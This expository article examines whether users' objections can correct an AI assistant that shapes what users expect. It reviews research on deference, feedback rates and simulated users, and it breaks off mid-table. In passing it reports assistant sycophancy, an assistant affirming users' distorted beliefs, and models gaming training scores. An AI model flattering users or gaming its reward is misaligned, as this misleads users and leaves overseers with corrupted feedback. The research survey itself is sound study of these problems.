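# Can User Pushback Correct an AI Assistant That Shapes What Its Users Expect?

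## The claim that users correct an assistant by objecting

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Most assistants run on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Assistants sometimes give wrong answers, for instance because the text they learned from is out of date, and their developers cannot check every answer before somebody reads it. Developers therefore rely in part on users, who can object to bad answers, and can use those objections to improve the system.

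How well users' objections correct an assistant depends on where users get their idea of a right answer. Someone who has read a law can catch an assistant's mistake about it, but someone who knows the law only from the assistant can't catch the mistake by comparing the answer with what they already think. As people take more of their questions to assistants, more of them may rely on the assistant for their idea of a right answer, and their objections or silence would then be weaker evidence of whether its answers are right.

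### From answer to correction

For an objection to correct an assistant, a chain of events has to run to its end:

1. The assistant answers a question.
2. The user compares the answer with an expectation.
3. The answer and the expectation do not match, and the user objects.
4. The assistant revises the answer.
5. The revision lasts, so that the same question gets the better answer next time.

Google and Microsoft both give product designers advice that follows this chain. *Let users give feedback*, a guidance page from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, recommends offering a feedback option whenever a system behaves "in a way that a user doesn't expect or want", and using the feedback to improve the model where possible. Microsoft advises designers to let users comment on individual outputs, and says the comments can be used to judge whether a system is fit to deploy and to train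 it. But it pairs this with a separate guideline to adapt cautiously.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to whole generations of models. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes its policy of "iterative deployment", under which the company releases a system, learns from real use and tries to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also lists public feedback among the recurring reasons for revising the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Such a revision changes what the models are trained to do, and they may take a while to catch up.

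Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn the chain into a training method. They observe that a user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer, and that a model with this message in its context can often produce a better one. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes but then restates the fact, and the user complains. The method then calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the complaint had been in the context from the start. Training makes the tokens that lose probability (here the needless restatement) less likely in future, and those that gain probability more likely. The method uses the complaint in place of a human label of the answer as good or bad.

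### Where the expectation comes from

The chain works only if the user's expectation comes from somewhere other than the assistant. Otherwise the comparison in the middle of the chain cannot detect an error. A person who sets a watch by the station clock cannot use the watch to find out that the clock is slow. Similarly, a user who learned a figure from the assistant and later asks for it again will find that the answer matches their expectation, whether or not the figure is right. The user therefore doesn't object, and the later steps in the chain don't happen.

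Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their responses, their method pushes the model towards whatever the user in the conversation values. That is almost by definition the right target for tone or format, but for a question of fact it is right only if the user can tell a true answer from a false one.

Users may not know whether they meet the premise. A tenant might learn a notice period from a friend who had asked the assistant, or from a web page whose author had done so. The tenant would sincerely report having heard it elsewhere, and two sources would seem to agree when both answers came from the assistant. The user needs *independent evidence*, meaning information from a source the assistant did not influence, such as the text of a statute, a letter from a landlord or an error message from a computer.

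### What an assistant believes, and where the belief sits

The last two links of the chain, revising the answer and making the revision last, depend on how a language model comes to produce its answers. OpenAI divides model development into preparing data, pre-training, post-training and further improvement after release. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, according to OpenAI's 2025 account of its ChatGPT updates, the company tunes the model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a developer can adjust them again after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues,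 reports that the software company Cursor ships a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

An assistant's *accumulated belief* is what it treats as true because of past training, stored memory or earlier conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define belief as what an observer can record, which is the position a model states when asked and the action it chooses when a task calls for one. For example, a model might state support for veganism, or it might book a vegan restaurant. They add that a model's internal state may not match either of these. Their definition is enough for asking whether users can correct an assistant, since users see only its answers and actions.

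A belief in the weights affects everyone who uses that version of the model, and it stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Stored memory consists of notes that the product keeps about one user and supplies to the model in later conversations, so a belief stored there affects only that user. The current conversation also shapes the answers, because the model processes the earlier messages each time it writes a new one. This influence normally ends when the conversation does, unless the product saves something from it.

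A *correction* is a lasting change in an accumulated belief that brings it closer to the truth. If a tenant objects to a wrong notice period, the assistant may apologise and give the right one. But if the change is confined to that conversation, the next tenant who asks will get the wrong figure again, and so might the same tenant a week later. A note in memory would help only one person. To help everyone, the objection has to reach the weights or some other part of the product that all users share. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes one such route, explaining that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. This training can also make errors last, and a lasting change towards a falsehood is not a correction even if many users asked for it.

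A user's *expectation* is what the user thinks a right answer looks like before reading the assistant's answer. It can be exact, such as a notice period of 60 days, or loose, such as a sense that notice periods run to weeks and not years. A user with a loose expectation can still notice gross errors, but can't tell whether the answer should be 30 days or 60.

*Pushback* is a user's message that doubts, disputes or rejects the assistant's answer, or insists on the user's own position, whether or not the user is right. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) instead uses the word for a model disputing a user's false statement. To avoid confusion, *contradiction* here means an assistant's answer that disputes a position the user has stated.

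### A worked example: the notice period

In a hypothetical example, an assistant tells 1,000 tenants that they must give 30 days' notice before moving out, when the law requires 60. At first, 100 of the tenants know the right figure from elsewhere, and 40 of them object. Most of the other 900 have no figure in mind, so they have no basis for objecting.

Over time, as the tenants keep relying on the assistant, some who knew the right figure move away, and the newcomers who replace them ask the assistant. Others give up their own figure for the assistant's. Researchers have measured this kind of deference in experiments. Now only 20 of the 1,000 tenants know that the law requires 60 days. If they object at the same rate as before, the developer receives 8 objections.

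Then a new version of the assistant gives the right answer. The 20 tenants who knew it are content. The other 980 have learned to expect 30 days, and if one in ten of them objects, the right answer draws 98 objections.

| Stage | Assistant's answer | Tenants who expect a different figure | Share who object | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 days (wrong) | 100 | 4 in 10 | 40 |
| After long reliance | 30 days (wrong) | 20 | 4 in 10 | 8 |
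| New version | 60 days (right) | 980 | 1 in 10 | 98 |

A developer who watched only the number of objections would draw the wrong conclusion twice, because objections can fall while an error persists and rise when it is corrected. The fall from 40 to 8 would look like an improvement, although the answer was still the same wrong one. The jump from 8 to 98 would look like a fault in the new version, although its answer was correct, and the obvious remedy would be to bring back the old version.

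The result does not depend much on the exact figures. Let *k* be the number of tenants who know the right answer and *m* the number who have come to expect the wrong one. With the same objection rates, the wrong answer draws 0.4*k* objections and the right answer draws 0.1*m*, so the right answer draws more objections whenever *m* is more than four times *k*. If 100 tenants know the law, this takes more than 400 others who expect 30 days, but if only 20 know it, it takes just over 80. An early correction would have met few objections, because few tenants had yet come to expect 30 days.

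The notice period for private tenants in England is a similar, real case. On 1 May 2026, the notice that tenants must normally give rose from one month to two, as City of Wolverhampton Council explains in its guidance. A model trained mostly on text from before that date could easily repeat the old figure.

The example assumes that the developer only counts objections. If a tenant quotes the statute, anybody can check it, and a developer who looks up the law when users object needs only one objection. Even 8 objections in 1,000 answers might then be plenty, and 98 mistaken ones would do little harm. The numbers matter most when a system learns automatically from how users react and nobody checks the underlying fact.

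### What users know that the assistant does not

The case for relying on users is much stronger than the notice-period example suggests, because many questions depend on things people know about their own lives that appear in no training data. OpenAI writes in its account of the Model Spec that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", or what the user intends or will do with the answer. According to the government's guide for landlords, *If your tenant wants to leave*, a landlord and tenant in England can agree in writing to a shorter notice period. A tenant with such an agreement is right to reject the answer "two months", and the assistant could not have known about the agreement.

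People who use an assistant for work also get evidence that doesn't depend on their expectations. If code that an assistant wrote crashes, the programmer sees an error message whatever they expected. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's model on users' reactions, argue that people with a job to finish are harder to fool than an artificial test, and that a model's attempts to game its score tend to lead to complaints. They add that this works only if the score captures what users want. Users can also miss problems, since code may run well and still contain a security flaw.

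Users have even more authority on matters of taste and purpose. If someone objects that a letter is too long or too formal, the objection cannot really be mistaken, because the standard is what that person wants. What a system offers can change what users want, but this seems to happen more slowly and less completely than picking up a wrong number.

The consequences of a mistake can give users independent evidence again, even where it had nearly disappeared. A tenant who gives 30 days' notice and then receives a demand for a second month's rent learns from the landlord that the law requires longer notice. The tenant learns this late and at their own expense, and the assistant can be corrected only if the tenant reports it. Still, such experiences make it unlikely that every user will share the assistant's mistake forever, at least on questions where being wrong has consequences.

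So the premise holds much better for some questions than for others, and an assistant may not be able to tell which sort of objection it has received. The same objection, "No, it's 30 days", could come from a tenant with a signed agreement or from one who got the figure from the assistant's previous version.

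## How an assistant's answers change what users believe

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice to give, and it answers "30 days". The tenant may put the figure in a letter to the landlord and then forget it. Or the tenant may come to believe that the law requires 30 days, and repeat this to a friend months later. The tenant may even judge other answers by the figure, and assume that "two months" in a leaflet is a misprint.

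Accepting an answer, changing a belief and changing a standard affect correction differently. Someone who accepts an answer without changing their beliefs can still notice an error next time, if they know anything about the matter. Someone whose belief has changed no longer sees the mismatch that would have made them object. Someone whose standard has changed may object to the right answer, as 98 tenants did in the notice-period example. Psychologists have measured acceptance many times, beliefs less often and usually within minutes of the conversation, and standards hardly at all.

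### Accepting an answer without checking it

*Deference* means adopting an assistant's answer without checking it, or despite one's own contrary judgement. It is often sensible, because a person who knows little about a subject will usually do better by following a source that is mostly right. A high rate of agreement with an assistant therefore does not show that anything is wrong. To identify misplaced deference, experimenters arrange for the assistant to be mistaken.

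Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory, and about two-thirds could consult ChatGPT while they worked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

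People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. Because the puzzles with wrong answers were chosen at random, the drop from 46% to 32% must come from the assistant. Some people evidently gave up a solution they would have found alone. People with the assistant opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed a wrong answer about four times in five. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the assistant, and it did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers grew.

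Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning. In their third experiment, they tried to reduce it by paying about half of 450 online participants for each correct answer and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right. With money and feedback, the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected more than doubled, from 20% to 42%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, and people still followed most of the wrong answers they had looked up. The experiments measured acceptance and confidence, but did not test whether participants still believed the wrong answers later.

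### Saying "I don't know"

Having an answer available can also affect whether people think they know enough to answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so that the model would nearly always get them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

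In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the third, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When wrong answers cost 10 cents each, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

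Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may alter the threshold at which people decide they know enough. This would matter because people who no longer notice their own ignorance have no reason to look anything up. A simpler explanation of the results is that people require as much certainty as before, but stop saying "I don't know" because the AI's answer makes them feel more certain. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to take the AI away and ask new questions, but these experiments measured people only while they had its advice.

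### Five conversations with an advisor

People who use an assistant every day could in principle learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analysis plans. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. In one question, they had to decide which is smoother for its size, a billiard ball or the Earth. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, one at a time, and answered each again.

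The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

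| Experiment | Participants | Saw the true answers? | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

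The very high figures in the first two experiments come from the questions people felt least sure about, where it is easy to change one's mind. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how often people would switch answers by chance. If a person's confidence in their first answer is *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of switching is (1 − *c*)/2, which ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. In the first experiment this baseline averaged 40%, so even an advisor that participants had just seen fail four times led people to switch more often than they would by chance.

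As a harder test, the third experiment ended with a conversation about the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Chance would produce a switch about 3% of the time. Among people who had seen the true answers, 67% switched when the advisor had been right until then, and 21% when it had always been wrong. Among people who had not seen them, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. So without seeing the true answers, people who had received bad advice four times in a row were about as easy to talk out of a correct answer as people who had received good advice.

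Outside checks also had a drawback, because confirmation that the advisor had been right left people more vulnerable when it finally argued for a falsehood (67% versus 38%). In ordinary use, an assistant that is right about most things may likewise come to be trusted without checking, since each answer that a user checks and finds correct is a reason not to check the next one.

The AI advisor was persuasive from the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with it in that conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human advisor. Participants were not told which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The AI's success rate was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a reliable increase, and 55% after a mixed record. A comparison that accounted for how often the advisor was defending the correct answer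 did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. On balance, people seem to have started with a high opinion of the AI and lowered it when they saw evidence of error.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which also used questions people felt sure about, those without feedback switched to true answers 81% of the time and to false ones 48% of the time. But resisting a false answer did not make them warier of the advisor later. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own view, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If users of real assistants behave like this, someone can reject an answer about notice periods and still take the next answer, about deposits, on trust.

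### Explanation, flattery and repetition

Part of the effect came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, other participants received only a one-line message naming an answer without reasons. The message changed the answers of 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people defer more readily to a system that appears to have the relevant mental abilities, and that describing a system as "reasoning" or "understanding" encourages this impression. The comparison fits this possible explanation but doesn't prove it, because a conversation differs from a one-line message in other ways too.

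Flattery is one feature of an assistant's answers that has been linked to persuasion. Jones and colleagues had a language model tag 3,563 conversations for features such as mathematical argument, appeals to authority and praise. When the advisor's first message flattered the participant, the odds that it would persuade them were about two and a half times as high as when it did not. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something that accompanied it may have persuaded people instead. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and it still persuaded most of them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a separate 2026 study in *Science*, by Cheng and colleagues, in which *sycophancy* (an assistant's tendency to agree with the user whatever the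 evidence says) increased users' trust and dependence.

Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no better at resisting the advisor. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better at resisting it.

Repeated use alone changed little. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the true answers, the advisor persuaded people about as often in the fourth conversation as in the first. But each conversation concerned a new question, whereas a tenant might read the same figure from an assistant several times. *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that some misinformation researchers have argued that merely repeating a false claim lends it support, but adds that results vary with the setting.

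In these experiments, people stated a view and how confident they were in it immediately before and after each conversation. This measured changes in belief, but it can't show how long the changes lasted or whether an answer people accepted in one conversation became their standard for judging answers in another.

Their size may also differ in everyday use. All participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and the fourth, which had a broader sample, did not include a group that received no feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. The model was told to persuade them and was allowed to state falsehoods, while an ordinary assistant that gets a notice period wrong is not trying to persuade anyone. But people usually ask an assistant about things on which they have no firm view, and participants were most easily persuaded on such questions.

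The finding about feedback seems more reliable than the exact percentages, because it appeared both in a comparison of the first two experiments and within the third, which randomly assigned who saw the true answers. Users rarely get such prompt and clear feedback in real life. The tenant who gives 30 days' notice hears from the landlord weeks later, and someone who asks about a point of history may never find out whether the answer was right.

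### When the assistant disputes a false belief

Sometimes the assistant is right to contradict the user. For example, a tenant who still expects 30 days may ask for help with a letter, and a good reply would mention that the law has changed. *Pushback in a Haystack* examines how well such contradictions work. The researchers put false statements from exam questions into requests to seven language models. In some requests a student wanted search terms on the topic, and in others a professor wanted academic papers. Neither asked whether the statement was true.

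About 65% of the replies disputed the statement somewhere. But the replies averaged 47 lines, and the disputing phrases appeared in only two or three of those lines. Many of the phrases were hedged, for instance calling the statement an oversimplification when it was false. In 29% of all replies, the model both disputed the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually giving the approval first.

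The researchers then showed different kinds of replies to 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person read five replies to the student's request, listed three search terms they would use, and rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only replies that called the statement wrong outright, without any approval, reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those replies, participants rated the statement as inaccurate only 47% of the time in English and 44% in German, compared with 29% in both languages after hedged replies.

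Chinese speakers were an exception. Only replies that approved first and then hedged reliably moved them in the right direction. Differences in style between languages might explain this, but the Chinese speakers also reported more education than the others, so the cause is unclear.

A model can talk students out of answers they are 95% sure of, but fail to correct a false statement that online workers have only just read. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. The students discussed only the disputed question, while the online workers were looking for search terms and could find three good ones without noticing that the statement was false.

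A developer would have trouble seeing this sort of failure. The tenant sends the letter with 30 days in it, even though the assistant's reply mentioned two months. The tenant doesn't object because they noticed nothing wrong, and anyone who reads the transcript finds a correct statement of the law and no complaint.

As a simple remedy, the researchers also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. Models then disputed false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when a user asked directly whether the statement was true. However, models also disputed correct statements more often.

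### What remains after the conversation

A belief that faded when the conversation ended would have little effect on later objections. The best evidence of a more lasting effect comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, interacting with biased AI systems changed people's own judgements and strengthened their biases. The effect was larger than when people interacted with one another, partly because AI systems tend to exaggerate biases and partly because of how people perceive AI systems. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

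Of the experiments described here, Glickman and Sharot's come closest to showing a change in the standard people judge by. Such a change can affect judgements even in cases where the AI never gave an answer. But these experiments covered perception, emotion and social matters, where people have nothing like a statute to consult, and beliefs about exact facts may change differently. Shaw and Nave's theory also allows for repeated use of AI to reshape intuition in the long run, but their experiments did not test this.

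Reliance on an assistant can also leave people less able to check it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI cut the time students spent on maths problems but also reduced how much they retained, a loss that calculators and search engines had not caused. This finding concerns learning rather than false belief, but a student who never learned a method cannot use it to catch a wrong answer.

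Records of real use show that some people adopt false beliefs, though rarely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk that the conversation would distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. Some ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspirators.

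The assistant tended to agree with something the user already suspected, and seldom invented the belief itself. The user then built on that agreement and asked again, and the distortion grew. Repetition does seem to matter here, though within a single conversation and with the user supplying much of the material.

These rates are probably too low for ordinary beliefs. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation alone, so they could detect a changed belief only if the user revealed it there. A tenant who reads "30 days", says thank you and closes the window leaves no sign of having learned something false. The mundane cases this method misses are likely to be far more common than the dramatic ones it detects.

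In the same research, conversations in which people had adopted a distorted belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it, received a lower share. People apparently marked the assistant down only when they had seen the damage. The comparison covers only users who chose to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. But it is consistent with the objections in the notice-period example, since users whom the assistant had misled about the facts were, if anything, more satisfied than the rest.

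### Asking for the user's answer first

If an assistant's answer tends to displace the user's own view, one remedy is to ask for that view before showing the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this before ChatGPT existed. One group made a decision alone, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could revise their decision. The researchers expected that people who had committed to a decision would want to know why the AI disagreed. Another group had to request the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers concluded that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI.

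More recent results suggest that the gain has limits. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered alone and stated their confidence before they met the advisor. Even so, in the third experiment, 44% of those who had a conversation and received no feedback abandoned a correct answer they were almost sure of. No group saw the advice before answering, so answering first may have helped somewhat, but it clearly was not enough to prevent this. Making people request the advice seems to do little for their willingness to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with nothing at stake declined to answer 2% of the time when they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and 1% of the time when it appeared automatically.

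Even if asking users what they expect before answering doesn't make them more careful, it records their expectation before the answer can change it. Suppose a tenant types "60 days", reads "30 days" and accepts it. The developer can then see that a tenant who would otherwise have looked satisfied disagreed at first and then gave way, and can look up the law.

The record protects only against the influence of the answer that follows it. If the tenant originally got the figure from the assistant, a wrong answer that matches it will still seem independently confirmed. The assistant could also ask where the figure came from. A tenant who has the lease open can say so, which would help a great deal, but one who got the figure secondhand may not know its origin.

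## What makes users object to an answer

Users may object when an answer differs from what they expected, whether or not it is wrong. If a rule has changed from 30 days to 60, a tenant who knows about the change might reply "No, it's 60 days" to an outdated answer, and one who doesn't might reply "No, it's 30 days" to an up-to-date answer, but only the first has caught a mistake. Treating pushback as a sign of error assumes that when an answer differs from what a user expected, the assistant is usually wrong.

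Researchers can use logs of real conversations to test whether pushback depends on error or on expectation. If it depends on error, users should object more to wrong answers than to right ones, whether or not the answers agree with them. If it depends on expectation, they should object more to answers that contradict them, right or wrong.

### Contradiction and error

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose contributors got free access in return for sharing their transcripts. It compared two kinds of reply to a position the user had stated as their own. The assistant clearly contradicted the position in 868 conversations and explicitly endorsed it in 953. One language model sorted the replies into these two groups without seeing the user's next message. Another decided whether that message was pushback,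 which included doubtful questions such as "are you sure?"

Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant contradicted them and 8.2% after it endorsed their view. Huang also had a language model rate whether the assistant's position was correct, and correctness made less difference. After contradictions, users pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was rated correct and 23.8% when it was rated incorrect. After endorsements, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%.

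The figures for contradictions suggest that users who were wrong stood by their position nearly as often as users who were right, since a user is usually mistaken when an assistant is right to contradict them. This inference is approximate because some of the contradictions rated incorrect were unwarranted refusals or quibbles rather than false statements.

The evidence that contradiction leads users to object is stronger than the evidence that error has only a weak effect. Huang added the split by correctness after seeing the main results, and its result depends on which model does the rating. A second model relabelled 150 of the contradictions. By its labels, users had pushed back after 11 of 80 correct contradictions (14%) and 17 of 64 incorrect ones (27%). That gap is as large as the one between contradictions and endorsements, but it is based on only 28 objections.

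AI judges may also underrate users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the answers with and without seeing the feedback. The larger model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. When only the revision made with feedback succeeded, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. If AI judges overlook faults that users can see, some of the answers that Huang's judge rated correct were wrong, and pushback is a more reliable signal than it appears. But a revision can resolve a complaint and still be wrong, and when people checked the real cases, they agreed only weakly with the AI about which complaints had been resolved.

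Huang's rates also apply only to clear-cut contradictions. In a random sample of 50 contradictions, about 8% to 10% of users pushed back. Some users leave instead of objecting, slightly more often after a contradiction. In a sample of 300 conversations where Huang counted leaving as not objecting, the pushback rates were 14.0% after contradictions and 6.7% after endorsements. Huang did not assign contradictions at random, so the two groups of conversations differ in topic and in other ways that could affect how often people object.

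### What one objection is worth

From these rates an observer can work out how far a single objection should raise the suspicion that an answer was wrong. The calculation uses the *likelihood ratio*, which here is the pushback rate for wrong answers divided by the pushback rate for right ones. A ratio of 1 would make an objection worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the new odds:

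odds of error after the objection = odds of error before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks that one in five of an assistant's contradictions is wrong. Out of 1,000 contradictions, the 200 wrong ones would draw about 48 objections (23.8%) and the 800 right ones about 154 (19.3%), so roughly three in four objections would be to right answers. The likelihood ratio is 23.8 ÷ 19.3, or about 1.23, which means an objection raises the probability that the contradiction is wrong from 20% to 24%.

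| Assistant's answer | Pushback if right | Pushback if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error after one objection (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the user | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.23 | 24% |
| Contradicts the user (second judge) | 13.8% | 26.6% | 1.93 | 33% |
| Endorses the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.69 | 30% |

Even by the second judge's figures, an answer that users object to is twice as likely to be right as wrong. The ratios are rough, and Huang's margins of error are wide enough that the true ratio in the first row could be 1. The ratios also average over all kinds of objection, from a quoted statute to a bare "that's wrong".

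A reply without pushback is even weaker evidence. In the first and third rows, it lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 19%, because most users don't object to wrong answers either. An objection is better evidence that the assistant disagreed with the user, with a ratio of 20.5 ÷ 8.2, or 2.5.

Several objections to the same answer are often not independent, which makes them weaker evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies from two collections, WildChat and ShareChat. Users disputed the assistant's answer 34.6% of the time when they had disputed the previous one, and 10.1% of the time when they had accepted it. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contain far more disputes than others. Five objections from one persistent user should therefore count for much less than five from different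 people. Objections from different people may not be independent either, because those people may have got the same figure from the assistant.

The notice-period example used invented objection rates, but Huang's real ones lead to a similar result. Suppose every tenant states a figure before the assistant answers, and nearly all of them expect 30 days. About 12% of those tenants would object to the wrong answer, "30 days", which endorses their figure, and about 19% would object to the right answer, "60 days", which contradicts it. Fixing the error would therefore increase pushback by more than half. With the second judge's figure of 14% for correct contradictions, the increase nearly disappears, but pushback still does not fall when the answer improves. This is only an illustration, since the rates come from conversations on many subjects and users may react differently to answers about notice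 periods.

### How often users object

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. In an early count, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examined 300 conversations from a public collection, each with at least two user messages. It excluded those that were offensive or not in English, leaving 223. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 instances, asked for clarification in 24, and praised the answer in 9. They told the model it was wrong in only 31, and in 18 of those they also said how to correct the answer.

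Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an automated count in which only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Part of the difference probably comes from short conversations, since one that ends after a single answer cannot contain feedback. Biswas and Lin looked only at replies to answers that the user could in principle check. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it.

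None of these figures shows how many errors pass without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure this by having language models look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The models found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The 79% includes many conversations with only one user message, where the user never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations with failures, the share was 50%. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same requests, but these exchanges also stopped after one answer, so they cannot show whether users now notice more of the failures.

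Some users are much more likely than others to object when an answer fails. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the same researchers rated how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Among the most fluent users, 59% of failures were visible in what the user wrote, compared with 12% among the least fluent. Part of this gap comes from the rating method, which counted refining an answer as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. Fluency here meant skill with AI, not knowledge of the subject. Still, a developer who relies on objections will learn mostly from a small and unusual group of users.

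As evidence, praise has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for carrying out a harmful request it should have refused. Like an objection, the praise showed whether the user got what they wanted.

### Why users let mistakes pass

A user who notices a problem may not mention it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. Eleven regularly used assistants for complex work such as coding or research, and five mostly asked for things like medical help or clothing recommendations.

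Several experienced users said that checking took too much effort. One looked only at the overall structure of an answer and called this "a gut check". Others knew that something was wrong but could not put it into words. Many found it quicker to start a new conversation, try another assistant or finish the work themselves. A developer reading the logs would see that the conversation had stopped, but not whether the user had left satisfied. Some less experienced users hadn't realised that they could correct the assistant.

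One participant's reason for not objecting relates directly to where users' expectations come from: "I hold back because I'm also learning from its response." Deferring may be sensible for someone who is still learning, but then the people with the least independent evidence may also keep quiet about the doubts they do have. This was one remark in a small set of interviews, so it can't show how common the attitude is.

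Better design can remove some of these obstacles. The researchers built a version of ChatGPT that let people highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two drafts side by side, or answer questions that helped them make a vague complaint specific. Twenty people used this version and the ordinary one, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the new tools. But they were writing about their own experiences, for example in a fellowship application, so they had information that the assistant lacked. The tools help people express what they already know, so they don't help someone whose only source is the assistant.

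### Why simulated users can mislead

Developers and researchers often test assistants on simulated users, which are language models playing a person. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but it is useful for studying pushback only if simulated users object to the same things as real ones.

Huang gave simulators the same conversations, up to the point where the assistant had contradicted or endorsed the user, and had them write the user's next message. The main simulator, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time after contradictions and 27.1% after endorsements. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right:

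| Assistant's answer | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
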